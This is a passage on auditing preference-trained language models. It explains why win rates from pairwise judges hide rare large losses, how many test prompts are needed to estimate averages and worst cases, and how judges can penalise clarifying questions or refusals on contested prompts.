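The last check is on the policy itself. Developers often measure its win rate against another model, but this leaves out the same information as the training data, because the judge again names only the winner. The option with rare large losses has a win rate of 95% but an average of −4.05. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation could choose it both times without seeing any sign of those losses.

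The audit should therefore also measure average and worst-case outcomes. If a program can check the work, it can provide the scores. For advice, experts could estimate how much each answer would help or harm the person who follows it.

Zhang and Ranganath's proof, discussed earlier, gives a principled reason to keep the win rate, because it is the only kind of evaluation that comparison data can support without further assumptions. They allow any increasing function h to rescale the preference probabilities before averaging. Under the Bradley–Terry model, setting h to the log-odds gives the average reward, up to a constant. On this view, an average of fitted scores looks more informative than a win rate only because of an assumption about how people choose.

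Being free to choose h doesn't remove the problem. Setting h to 1 for a certain win and −100 for a certain loss gives the risky option −4.05, its true average, but we chose those values by knowing the stakes, which we can't learn from the comparisons. The same h would also score a certain loss over a clumsy phrase as −100. The theorem is a good reason not to read average utility into comparisons, but we can still measure outcomes separately to get the information that comparisons lack.

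Any evaluation can usefully adopt one of Zhang and Ranganath's requirements, that outputs count in proportion to how often the policy produces them. A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs doesn't meet this requirement, because the policy may rarely write anything similar to them. The DPO loss doesn't meet it either. Training can improve the ranking of stored pairs while moving probability towards bad answers that appear in none of them, in which case the loss improves but the win rate falls.

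Averages take more data to estimate than win rates when a few outcomes dominate. With 100 test prompts, the risky option's win rate is accurate to about 4 percentage points, but its average is −4.05 plus or minus 4.3, so 100 prompts aren't enough to establish that the option is harmful. With 400 prompts the margin shrinks to 2.2, which is enough.

Worst cases are even harder to check. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. Even 3,000 prompts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. Writing prompts for situations where a mistake would be serious is more efficient, but the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

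Win rates can also penalise good behaviour on contested prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. These judges marked down systems for asking what an ambiguous request meant or for refusing an unsafe one. The researchers propose identifying contested prompts and removing them from the benchmark. A developer could also report results on these prompts separately to show how a system handles them.

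A policy can perform poorly for reasons other than the comparisons it was trained on. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used another model as the judge that labelled the data and measured win rates. On one dataset, RLHF improved the win rate much less than their theory predicted. They then replaced the learned reward model with the judge itself, so that training used the same standard as the evaluation. The win rate still didn't improve, so the optimisation was probably the cause. A developer can check for this problem by seeing whether the policy's average reward score rose during training. If it hardly moved, better labels are unlikely to help until the optimisation is fixed.
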